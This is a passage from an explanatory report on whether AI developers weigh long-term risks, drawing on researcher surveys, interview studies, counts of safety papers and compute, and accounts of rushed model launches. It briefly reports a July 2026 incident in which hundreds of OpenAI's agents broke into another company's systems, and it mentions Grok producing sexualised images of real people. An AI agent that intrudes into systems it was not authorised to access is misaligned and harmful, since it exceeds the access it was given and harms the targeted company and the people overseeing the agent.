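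The survey is still useful evidence of what researchers know. Most respondents thought that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe, but most knew little about an argument central to that concern. These findings are compatible, since a researcher can agree that a danger deserves attention and leave it to specialists.

### University, industry and frontier developers

Researchers in industry seem to worry about much the same things as those in universities. Karanam reports that the 3 per cent figure for existential risk was consistent across the two groups. In the UCL survey, 9 per cent of researchers in firms named jobs as their main worry and 7 per cent named hype, compared with 7 and 4 per cent of those in universities and research organisations. Hardly anyone in a firm named environmental damage. Researchers in firms were also more likely to say that the public worries too much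 about AI's risks.

Academic and industry researchers differed only slightly on how companies should acquire training data, and the difference was not statistically significant. About 47 per cent of academic researchers thought that companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission. Among industry researchers, 43 per cent agreed, although such a rule would cost many AI companies a great deal.

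Field's survey may show a wider gap over how fast to develop AI, but only 18 people in the sample worked in industry. Among industry respondents, 36 per cent (at most six or seven people) wanted more powerful AI as fast as possible, compared with 23 per cent of academics, so two or three different answers would have closed the gap. Industry respondents also agreed slightly more often that catastrophic risks are overstated.

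"Industry" is also too broad a category to show what frontier developers think, because it includes people who build recommendation systems for shops as well as people who train the largest models. AI Impacts believes that its survey under-represents staff of frontier companies because they now publish less in the conferences and journals from which it draws its sample. The UCL team warns that secrecy will make industry researchers harder to reach as companies come to dominate the field.

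Some of those staff have stated their views outside surveys. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote that AI's developers "earnestly believe" their work might kill everyone by the end of the decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that his former colleague Evan Hubinger, whose job at Anthropic is to align its models with human values, put the chance of human extinction within ten years above 10 per cent. Hubinger's estimate is more alarming than the median in the AI Impacts survey because it concerns extinction alone and sets a deadline. Coxon presents his claim as the general view of his former colleagues. It may be, but two people who chose to speak out, one of whom works on safety, cannot establish what thousands of others think.

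The large surveys are also old by the standards of the field. UCL asked its questions in mid-2024 and AI Impacts in December 2024, so neither survey covers researchers' reactions to the attack in July 2026, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. The Cybernews poll came after that attack, but it had 103 respondents, so a result near 40 per cent would have a margin of error of nine or ten points even with a random sample. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent of those polled found it very plausible that AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 per cent found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted developers to slow work on the most powerful models, 15.7 per cent wanted a temporary halt, and a quarter preferred to keep the current pace.

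## Interviews with people who build AI products

Interviews give better evidence than surveys of what people do about a worry, because the interviewer can ask what happened next. A researcher who says in a survey that AI might cause a catastrophe may never have raised the subject at work. Interviews published since 2019 suggest that product developers have become much more aware of possible harm, but that this awareness often changes little unless a law, a customer or a formal requirement backs it up.

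### The review of 161 studies

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest account. "Responsible AI" is the industry's name for work on fairness, privacy, transparency, safety and accountability in AI products. The team searched several databases, followed citations between papers, and read all 161 studies without help from generative AI. The field is young, and the review found two studies from 2019 and 49 from 2024.

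Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews, with an average of 27 participants. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which a researcher watches people work and asks them about it, and two ran controlled experiments. Nearly all the evidence is therefore what people chose to tell a researcher. Interviewees may exaggerate their own scruples or their employer's faults, and interviewers can rarely check what they hear against company records.

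The studies also cover a narrow range of people, with only nine including participants from Asia. The review gives inconsistent figures for the United States, 130 studies in one place and about 38 per cent in another. Five of the nine reviewers work for Microsoft, which has an interest in how the industry looks, though their findings are hardly flattering.

The clearest change over time is that later interviewees were more aware of issues such as fairness and transparency. Studies from 2019 to 2022 often found developers who had never thought these issues relevant to their work, and some who believed their work raised no such problems. In more recent studies, even staff with no formal responsibility for these issues could explain why they mattered. This could partly reflect who agreed to take part, since most of the studies had different participants.

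For *Experiencing and Addressing the Moral Ambivalence of Developing Digital Technology* (2025), Vaast interviewed 55 AI developers in 2020 and 43 in 2023. Deng and colleagues report that 26 people took part both times. The developers saw a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important, whatever their own experience of the work. But ChatGPT came out between the two rounds, so anyone in the industry would have heard more talk about ethics by 2023. Vaast's main subject is moral ambivalence, in which a developer sees reasonable arguments for opposite courses of action, and greater awareness of ethics may not resolve it.

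Awareness is also hard to define. The review cites a comparison in which American technology workers worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while Chinese workers expected it to narrow regional income gaps. Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese answers as a sign of low awareness. But people who expect good long-term consequences have still considered the long term, as Arthur Samuel had when he decided that AI was no threat.

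Formal roles have also become more common. In early studies, developers discovered bias in their models by chance or through informal conversations at work. Some companies told them to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful bias. Since 2023, researchers have found more companies with specialist posts, regular fairness tests and oversight committees. Some staff now have performance targets that include documentation.

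These measures cost money, but a company can set up a committee without giving it any power over a launch. Deng and colleagues think responsible AI may be following a pattern seen after the United States passed laws against discrimination at work. Employers set up personnel procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of diligence even where little else had changed. The reviewers do not count how many products turned out differently because of the new roles, which would be the best test.

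### Training, deadlines and support

Training has lagged behind awareness, so even conscientious developers can miss harms. More than 120 of the studies found that people lacked the expertise for responsible-AI work, including some whose job it was. In one study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data, although a model can often infer it from other details. In another, developers ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding them, then picked some and used them to justify the model.

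According to more than 120 studies, companies gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Staff working on responsible AI usually had to fit into timetables and budgets set by the teams building the model or product. Participants in two recent studies said this left time only for superficial bias checks. Leaders often resisted proposals for work that would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups had even less time to spare because they were trying to survive.

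Over six years, people at many companies complained that they had too little time and staff. One such complaint would prove little, because almost every department in every company wants more of both, but the repetition makes it harder to dismiss. The studies also describe specific effects, such as checks that became box-ticking exercises and specialists who worked well beyond their formal roles until they burned out.

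### What developers counted as harm in 2019

Two small studies by researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland show what the work was like before most companies had formal roles for it. *Implementing Ethics in AI* (Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson, 2019) is based on interviews with eight people on three healthcare projects, all still at the prototype stage. The developers could think of ways their systems might hurt someone, but these concerns were "detached from their current work". No team had discussed how its system might affect the people it was meant for.

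One of the systems used speech to help diagnose memory illness, and patients could take the test unsupervised. Its developers thought it was enough to stress that the system did not make the formal diagnosis and to leave responsibility with the user. One developer said the team had talked about the risks of such systems, but "it doesn't really affect what we do".

Another team was building a statistical tool to detect social marginalisation. The team's data analyst said the tool might affect how a region distributed money, or lead a school to take useless action, but that "no one is going to die because of it". The analyst identified a possible social harm but set it aside because it was not physical.

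The second study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2019), covered six people at five companies, the largest of which had more than 100,000 employees. All six said it was useful for their organisation to take ethics into account, but that their AI development practices did not do so. They thought of harm mainly as physical injury and often ignored systemic effects, which arise when many machines and people respond to one another. The researchers' example is that people may drive differently near self-driving vehicles, which could confuse the vehicles.

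Some of the six described precautions their teams had taken. The head of development at a small healthcare company said the team had removed some functions to make the system more predictable. Another respondent's team used its system only in confined spaces. Both teams acted because they worried about errors they could observe fairly soon.

Formal requirements seem to have mattered too. Of the three healthcare teams, only the one working on marginalisation had transparency as a formal requirement, and it was also the only one that made sure it understood its algorithms in depth. The other two relied on bought-in components whose workings they largely could not see. But the marginalisation team also stood out for its mathematical knowledge, so the requirement may not be the whole explanation.

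Fourteen people are too few to represent an industry, and the interviewers built their questions around ideas such as transparency and accountability, which gave respondents little reason to talk about the distant future.

### From a worry to a changed product

At Larkfield, the invented company from the first section, a tester wrote a memo about a long-term risk and two executives filed it. The interview studies help explain why such a memo may get no further, and why many people never write one.

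Few people have time set aside to look for problems. For *That's important, but* (2023), Do, Pang and colleagues interviewed 20 computer scientists, nine of whom worked mainly on AI, at ten North American universities. They asked about unintended consequences, including those a researcher could have foreseen. The scientists considered these important but rarely tried to anticipate them. They had no established method for doing so, and academic careers reward quick publication. Most of what they built was not for sale, so commercial pressure cannot be the only cause of short-term thinking.

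Engineers in some industries use hazard analysis to work out, before building a system, how it could fail and whom the failure would hurt. Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), in *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, interviewed eight people with relevant experience and found formal hazard analysis mainly in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Elsewhere, teams often skipped it because they thought it took too long. One interviewee had developed a new method and tried it at a company, where people liked the thinking behind it but found it too complicated for the team's schedule.

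Some organisations also had a reason not to look for hazards, since a record of a known hazard could make them culpable later. Meta's internal research on teenagers created the same kind of risk. This fear may have affected Martelaro and colleagues' study too. They approached 37 people to get eight interviews, and two of the eight asked to see the questions first to make sure they had approval to talk.

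Problems are even harder to notice when several companies each build part of a product. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, interviewed 16 developers who build software on models that others have trained, and surveyed 86 more. These developers knew a good deal about how AI can fail, but often did too little about it while preparing a project and choosing a model, when changing plans would have been easiest. The company that trained the model may never see how people use the finished product. As a result, everyone involved could miss a harm that depends on both the model and its use.

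Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, studied staff who try to bring ethics into technology companies from within. The study drew on 25 interviews, according to a Stanford HAI policy brief on the research, *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics in Technology Companies* (2023). These employees struggled to get attention for ethics in companies organised around product launches, and found it difficult to express ethics in the metrics their companies used to set goals.

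Drawing on 75 interviews with technologists, including developers, researchers and activists, *Epistemic Power in AI Ethics Labor* (Widder, 2024) also found that some kinds of ethics work had gained legitimacy by relying on automation and numbers. This puts slow harms at a disadvantage. A team can measure this week whether a recruitment program rejects more women than men, but it has no figure for how much judgment recruiters will have lost after five years of using the program.

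Even a persuasive case needs someone with the authority to act on it, and responsible-AI staff seldom control the launch date. Some researchers have proposed review boards with a say over high-risk systems, but Deng and colleagues report that such boards are still rare and often lack clear authority. Frequent reorganisations also cut Ali's interviewees off from people they had worked with. A manager who agrees to a safeguard may be running a different team within months.

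Finally, asking for a delay can be a bad choice for the person who asks, even when the delay would be well worth it for customers, because she bears much of the burden. Suppose Larkfield's tester asks for two more months to prevent a harm that she thinks has a one-in-five chance of appearing within three years. Her team will certainly miss its sales target, and everyone will know why. If the delay works, the harm won't appear, and her colleagues won't be able to tell her warning from a false alarm. If she keeps quiet and the harm does appear, she and her managers may have moved to other jobs by then.

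Ali and colleagues found that people who raised ethical issues took on great personal risk, especially if they came from marginalised backgrounds. Other studies in the review describe insecure jobs, and colleagues who chose work with more resources instead. This research describes these pressures better than it shows how often companies punish people who speak up. Interviews with people who struggled to be heard may also miss cases in which a manager agreed to a request.

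One person Martelaro and colleagues interviewed had worked at a company that tried to reward foresight. Employees who reported a potential failure received a bonus if it later occurred. But a warning that led somebody to prevent the failure would apparently have earned nothing.

Laws and customers influence companies' decisions more reliably. Practitioners in many studies said they won support by pointing to existing or expected regulation, and in a few studies they said teams took explainability more seriously once customers asked for it. An employee who asks for a delay is then protecting the company from a fine or a lost sale, and no longer seems to be acting on a private scruple. Privacy came first in all four surveys in the review that compared practitioners' priorities, and European and Californian law already regulated it. But this approach works best for harms that legislators or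 customers have already recognised, so someone worried about an effect that may appear in ten years can usually cite neither regulation nor customer demand.

### Ordinary products and frontier developers

Most of this research concerns ordinary products, such as programs that help choose job applicants or recommend films. It most often examines fairness testing, making models easier to interpret, and documentation. These tasks can be relevant to long-term consequences, but a fairness test of a hiring program usually measures how the current model treats different groups, not how a decade of its use would change the profession.

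Hardly any of the studies seem to cover anything beyond the next release. Deng and colleagues do not count how many ask about long-run consequences, but the subject is not among the main themes of their review. Partial exceptions include studies of staff who monitor released systems for effects on society. Gao and colleagues deliberately limited their study to immediate technical harms and excluded existential risk. Because few interviewers asked developers about the distant future, the interviews do not show that developers never think about it.

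There is even less evidence about frontier developers. Most of the reviewed studies examine older kinds of machine learning, such as models that predict or classify, and the search ended in August 2025. The reviewers say researchers still need to study OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. Their search terms included "safety" and "red teaming" (attacking a system to find its faults), so they would probably have found many interviews with frontier staff if they existed. They also note that limited access to people inside companies is a serious constraint.

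Deng and colleagues expect that the pace and high stakes of frontier work may create different pressures from those in established technology companies. A safety researcher at a frontier developer may find it easier to be heard, because the chief executive has often voiced the same worry in public. But the researcher may find it harder to get a release delayed, because a competitor could release its model first.

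## Counts of safety papers, staff and computing power

Hardly anybody has interviewed the people who build frontier models, but outsiders can count some of the resources their employers devote to safety. These counts are better evidence of a company's priorities than speeches are, because the same researchers and chips could have been used to develop the next product. Safety research appears to have grown quickly from almost nothing but to remain a small part of AI research. Companies publish most on the kinds of safety research that also improve their products. The best-known promise of computing power for safety was largely not kept, according to people who knew the team that was supposed to receive it.

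### Papers across the field

Until recently, the most cited papers in machine learning almost never mentioned harm. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist, and her colleagues studied 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. Birhane's *Automating Ambiguity* (2022) describes how they went through more than 3,500 sentences, noting which values each paper promoted and how far it discussed possible negative effects. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) reports that in the first version of the study, the most common value was performance, which appeared in 87 per cent of the papers. Only about 1 per cent discussed possible harm. Scientists write papers to win over reviewers, so this is good evidence of what the field rewarded but weaker evidence of what researchers privately thought.

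In 2020, NeurIPS began requiring authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible harm to society. Authors who thought this did not apply to them could say so. A year later, the conference replaced the statement with a checklist, where one of many items is whether the authors have discussed negative effects. Writing a paragraph to satisfy a rule takes little effort, so these statements reflect stated concern more than actual priorities.

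Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory searched more than 260 million scholarly publications and found that about 2 per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 dealt with safety, according to DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024).

A more recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Their share roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, stayed between 5 and 7 per cent throughout, and safety papers overtook them in 2025.

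Language models make mistakes in this kind of sorting. When a second model disagreed with the first, a human reviewer sided with the original label in 96 of 131 cases. Errors on that scale could shift any one year's figure, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold rise. Worry about the long run may have contributed to the rise, but chatbots also gave researchers many new faults to study and publish on.

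Nearly three quarters of the 2,182 safety papers were about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming, or training models to behave as intended, none of which is directly about catastrophe. Only 28 dealt mainly with biological risk, tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception by models, or control (preventing a model from doing damage even if it is trying to). Silva concludes that the risks used to justify the field are almost absent from its published work.

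That conclusion is too strong. Another 113 papers were about scalable oversight, a modern version of a problem Wiener raised. Many interpretability researchers also hope to detect deception. A count of conference papers also leaves out the many tests for dangerous capabilities that companies report in documents accompanying their models.

### How the definition changes the share

Claims about how much attention safety gets can differ widely even when they are based on the same papers. The table uses Silva's totals for 2020 to 2025, with three definitions of safety and two denominators.

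| What counts as safety | Papers | Share of all papers | Share of safety and ethics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk only | 28 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| All safety research, as Silva defines it | 2,182 | 3.1% | 34% |
| Safety and ethics together | 6,408 | 9.2% | 100% |

A critic could truthfully put safety's share of AI research at 0.04 per cent and a defender at 9.2 per cent, or at 12.4 per cent by counting only 2025. Silva's middle definition also involves a judgement, since it excludes general work on making AI systems reliable. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap!* (2025), a similar study, used a wider definition of safety that included robustness and explainability.

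Silva mainly aims to criticise the narrow definition, which comes from the companies that train frontier models. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none names Black communities. Silva acknowledges that this is partly because the instructions to the language model sent most research on social bias to the ethics category. But some of the ethics papers found that safety measures, either filters for toxic language or alignment training, harmed speakers of African American English, and this research still did not count as safety.

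Neither category closely matches work on long-run consequences. The narrow definition of safety leaves out lasting social harm, and the ethics category includes simple fairness tests of current models, so the best estimate is a range.

### What the companies publish

Counts of the whole field are weak evidence about frontier developers. For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) collected the 80 papers on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches. They also asked whether each approach would help a company's reputation, prepare it for regulation or make its products more useful.

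| Approach | Papers | Main benefit to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | More helpful, less offensive chatbots |
| Interpretability | 19 | Attracts talent and may lead to better models |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | Lets customers use AI where errors are costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety and satisfies regulators |
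| Reducing power-seeking | 3 | Little, and it may make AI less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | More dependable answers |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little in the near term |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 | Helps with privacy law and reputation |
| Deliberately faulty models for study | 1 | Little, and it may create legal liability |

Safety by design means looking for new kinds of AI whose safety would be easier to prove. The search found no papers on two other approaches, control and the safety of interacting AI systems. The zero for interacting systems is misleading, because DeepMind had a team working on them and the search did not cover some of its relevant papers.

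Delaney and colleagues expected companies to have little reason to pursue research on deliberately faulty models, interactions between systems, or safety by design. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it also creates a record that it knew its products might deceive.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) made a wider count that included research on products already in use. It covered 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper according to where its authors worked, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. On this measure, safety and reliability made up 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities', though the companies published less overall.

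The companies paid much less attention to what happens after release. Only 4 per cent of their papers dealt with areas such as misinformation, persuasion, medicine, finance or false answers. Six papers concerned the influence of AI on behaviour and related faults, and none of those studied addiction or emotional attachment to chatbots. Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for keywords, so they may have missed some papers. Harm of this kind builds up slowly, and the companies have the best data on it because they record how people use their products.

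Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a preoccupation with existential risk. The second explanation makes it harder to accuse companies of short-term thinking, because a company that neglects addiction so that it can study loss of control is still thinking about a long-term danger, just a different one.

Trends within a company are even harder to interpret. A blog post, *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), used a language model to judge from their titles whether 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from DeepMind were about safety. The safety share rose at OpenAI and slightly at DeepMind, but fell steadily at Anthropic, the company best known for safety. The blogger acknowledges that this may be because Anthropic's product teams began to publish more. If a company publishes ten safety posts a year while its other posts rise from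 ten to thirty, the safety share falls from 50 to 25 per cent without any cut in safety research.

Paper counts may also become a worse guide to safety effort as companies grow more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found some decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind. Companies also have good reasons to keep some safety research private, since describing a defence can help an attacker get round it.

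### Safety work that improves the product

A company that cared nothing about safety would still have reason to do much of this research. The largest category in Delaney's count includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and developers then train the model to give more of the kinds they prefer. Researchers first developed it as a safety technique, but it also made chatbots far more helpful. Delaney and colleagues accept that no clear boundary separates safety research from work on capabilities. A company could therefore report a large total by counting ordinary product development as safety research.

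Some safety work might increase the danger. To find out whether a model can act on its own, testers may have to give it better tools and instructions, and developers can learn from these how to build more capable agents.

Defenders of such research reply that safety methods have to work on models that people want to use. If a method makes a model much less useful, customers will move to a competitor that doesn't use it. Altman and Brockman similarly called for "harmony of safety and capabilities" in May 2024. For some faults, the two goals are almost the same. A model that gives false answers annoys customers, and it also makes it harder for its developers to notice when something is wrong.

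The defenders are right that profitable research can reduce risk. A car maker whose seat belts attract buyers still saves lives, but it gives up nothing by fitting them, so they are weak evidence of how much it values safety. Training on human feedback is likewise weak evidence that AI developers prioritize safety, even if it has prevented a great deal of harm.

Research with little commercial benefit is better evidence that developers consider long-term consequences, but there was not much of it. The three approaches that Delaney and colleagues expected companies to neglect had three papers in total, out of 80. Interpretability is more encouraging, because its benefits to the company are uncertain and indirect. Anthropic wrote most of the interpretability papers, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that the company's history and values may explain this better than ordinary incentives do.

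### Staff

Outsiders know less about safety staff than about safety papers. Frontier developers do not seem to publish comparable headcounts, and any headcount would depend on who is classed as safety staff. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company with twelve safety researchers, has 60 researchers among its 400 employees. It could say that safety researchers make up 20 per cent of its research staff or 3 per cent of its workforce. If it also counts 28 people who block abusive customers, safety staff make up 10 per cent of the workforce.

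The best-documented team is OpenAI's Superalignment group, which the company set up in July 2023 to work out how to control AI more intelligent than people. Kahn (2024) reports in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team had about 25 members in May 2024, when both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its members to other parts of the company. At least six safety researchers from other teams had also left in the months before.

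In August, Fortune (2024) named eight people who had left OpenAI's wider group working on AGI safety, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. In October, Miles Brundage announced that he was leaving and that OpenAI would break up the AGI Readiness team he led.

These changes do not prove that OpenAI did less safety research overall, since people who moved to another team may have continued the same work and the company may have hired others. Altman and Brockman said they wanted to put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about controlling future ones. But the Superalignment team was meant to prepare for AI that nobody had yet built, and after OpenAI dissolved it, long-term work no longer had its own leaders or its own claim on the company's resources.

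A more recent remark suggests that such work had little standing at OpenAI. When the *New Yorker* asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", according to Tech Brew's summary of the magazine's investigation in April 2026. The remark is a poor guide to current staffing, because the representative may only have found the phrase unfamiliar, and because engineers moved to new duties after the incidents later that year.

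### OpenAI's promise of computing power

Computing power should be the most informative of the three measures because it is scarce and expensive. When OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, it promised that over the following four years it would devote to this work 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Lawfare called this "not a trivial commitment for a company whose main expense is computing power".

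OpenAI's promise covered only the computing power it had secured by July 2023, so the company could have kept it in full while giving the team a shrinking share of its total. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units by then and gave the team 20 of them over four years, or five a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year after that, the team's share would fall from 5 per cent in the first year to about 0.6 per cent in the fourth.

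The schedule was also unclear. One of Kahn's sources said nobody told the team whether the computing power would come in equal yearly amounts, or as 1 to 2 per cent a year at first and most of it in the fourth year. If most of it was due in the fourth year, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it disbanded the team after ten months.

But the team's experience makes that generous reading hard to accept. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI reviewed its computing budget every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra capacity in between. Its leaders routinely turned down the team's requests for more, even though the team's total use was far below the promised level. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* found that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent, on OpenAI's oldest hardware.

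Kahn's six sources were anonymous, and nearly every research team wants more chips than it gets. Five of the sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss Altman and the staff forced Altman's return, while one said it had existed from the start. But all six agreed on the main point, and Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute".

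OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. In August 2024 it told US senators that the promise had always covered safety work across the whole company, not just one team. This answer widened the definition of safety after the team no longer existed. If training on human feedback counts, OpenAI might have reached 20 per cent without running any experiments on controlling superintelligence. Outsiders cannot check this because the company has not published a breakdown.

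In August 2026, the month after hundreds of its agents broke into another company's systems, OpenAI said that its latest safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its computing needs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The figure matches the old promise only by coincidence. A job that used to take 100 units of computing power now takes 120, so monitoring uses one sixth of the total for the work it covers. That is still a substantial share if OpenAI's figure is right, but it is spent on watching models that already exist, whereas the Superalignment team was supposed to solve the problem before more dangerous ones arrived.

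## Records and insiders' accounts of product launches

Safety researchers can do little about a model if their employer releases it before they have finished testing. Since 2023, several companies have launched products over the objections of their own staff, and OpenAI has conceded that it compressed one set of tests to meet a launch date. The accounts do not show that any developer released a model it knew could cause a catastrophe. Many of the accounts also come from people who spoke anonymously, had fallen out with their employer or worked for a competitor.

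### Bing and Bard (2023)

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft presented a new version of its Bing search engine with a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology. "The race starts today," its chief executive, Satya Nadella, told reporters, according to Platformer's *Microsoft kickstarts the AI arms race*. Google released its own chatbot, Bard, about six weeks later.

Staff at Google and Microsoft had raised objections to their companies' chatbots before release. *In A.I. Race, Microsoft and Google Choose Speed Over Caution!*, a post by the blogger apicciano, reprints part of a *New York Times* investigation from April 2023 that drew on internal documents and 15 current and former employees. In March 2023, two Google employees whose job was to review AI products tried to stop the release of Bard because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. Ten months earlier, ethicists and other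 staff at Microsoft had warned in writing that a chatbot the company was planning might fill Facebook groups with false stories, make people worse at thinking critically and "erode the factual foundation of modern society".

The Microsoft documents are some of the best evidence that people inside a company thought about long-run consequences before a launch. Like the Larkfield memo, they show that the company knew of a risk, but not that this knowledge changed a decision, because Microsoft went ahead with the launch.

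The investigation also uncovered an internal email from Sam Schillace, a technology executive at Microsoft. He wrote that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" at that point to worry about "things that can be fixed later", and argued that the first company to introduce a product wins in the long run, sometimes by a matter of weeks. He did not literally tell anyone to ignore permanent harm, though a decline in critical thinking would be hard for a company to fix later. He wrote the email in March, after the Bing launch, so it cannot explain the decision to launch, but it is evidence of how one executive thought once the race had begun.

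The companies replied that they had limited the first release of their chatbots and built filters against hate speech and obviously harmful content. Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* reports that Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president in charge of search, testified in the US government's antitrust case that the company had not rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. The article's writer did not believe her. But in February 2023, an employee working on AI at Google told Fortune (2023) that the company had accelerated its timelines and was "trying to respond super quickly". The employee had less reason than Reid to protect the company, but may have known about only a few projects.

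Microsoft also put a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 into Bing in India before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI safety employee, described this in court in 2026, as TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* reports. She said the model posed no huge risk, but that OpenAI needed reliable procedures before its technology became more powerful.

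### GPT-4o (May 2024)

GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its new tests for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. Three people familiar with the matter told the *Washington Post* that safety staff felt pressed to rush these tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The testers did the work in one week, despite complaints from employees. One of the three people complained that OpenAI had planned a launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release.

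OpenAI confirmed much of this. A representative of the team responsible for the tests said that a week had been enough, but that the timing had been "squeezed". In April he had agreed with the company's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed before the model was ready and booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the advisers who review the results that they would have little time. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners, said the company had held back some multimedia features for further safety work, and promised more time in future.

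The fallback plan counts in OpenAI's favour, because a bad result could still have changed which model the public received. But the launch date would have stayed the same, and the plan depended on testers and advisers recognising a bad result very quickly. The employees who complained expected this model to pass but, like Campbell, worried about what would happen when a later model failed.

The week also covers only part of the testing. In a statement on the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI says that more than 100 outside red-teamers had access to various versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release. Both figures may be correct, since the red-teamers would have worked on unfinished versions, while the team that tested for catastrophic risks had to wait for the model OpenAI meant to launch.

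### o3 (April 2025)

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave testers from months to days, according to Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week for a new model, o3, compared with six months for GPT-4. A current tester called the practice reckless and said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less." OpenAI released o3 later that month.

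The report, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises, contains two other complaints that may matter more than the number of days. One concerns OpenAI's commitment to check whether extra training on specialised data could make a model more useful for purposes such as building biological weapons. An ordinary test can miss an ability that such training would bring out. According to the report, OpenAI had done these checks only on older, less capable models.

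The second complaint was that OpenAI tested "checkpoints", versions of a model saved during development. A former technical employee called this bad practice. OpenAI answered that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, and its *o3-mini System Card* lists a near-final checkpoint among the versions evaluated. Both sides agree that OpenAI tested checkpoints, so the dispute is over whether they differed enough from the final models to matter.

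Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to gains from automated testing.

### Grok (2025 to 2026)

In January 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI stopped its chatbot, Grok, from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that the change followed widespread criticism that users were victimising women and children. Safety teams at Musk's social network X had already warned managers repeatedly that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities, according to two people quoted in The Washington Post's *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*. They also said that xAI's own safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while rivals had dozens.

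Other insiders make similar claims. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports that Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, is suing the company. He alleges that it fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to give its leaders a presentation on safety. One former employee told The Verge that there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company". Musk gave a different explanation for a wave of departures. According to The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns*, he said that xAI had parted with some people in a restructuring to improve "speed of execution".

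Commercial pressure probably played a part. According to heise online's *Media report*, two employees said that Musk had been pushing to make Grok more popular since he left his government post in May 2025. But the former employee who spoke to The Verge also said that Musk wanted a less restricted model because he saw safety measures as censorship. If so, a longer test would have made little difference, because staff had already identified the danger and xAI restricted the tool only after the public complained.

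### GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (2026)

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it said its own tests had confirmed the final version's safeguards against serious misuse for hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had not been able to check this version properly. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that the model was safe to release.

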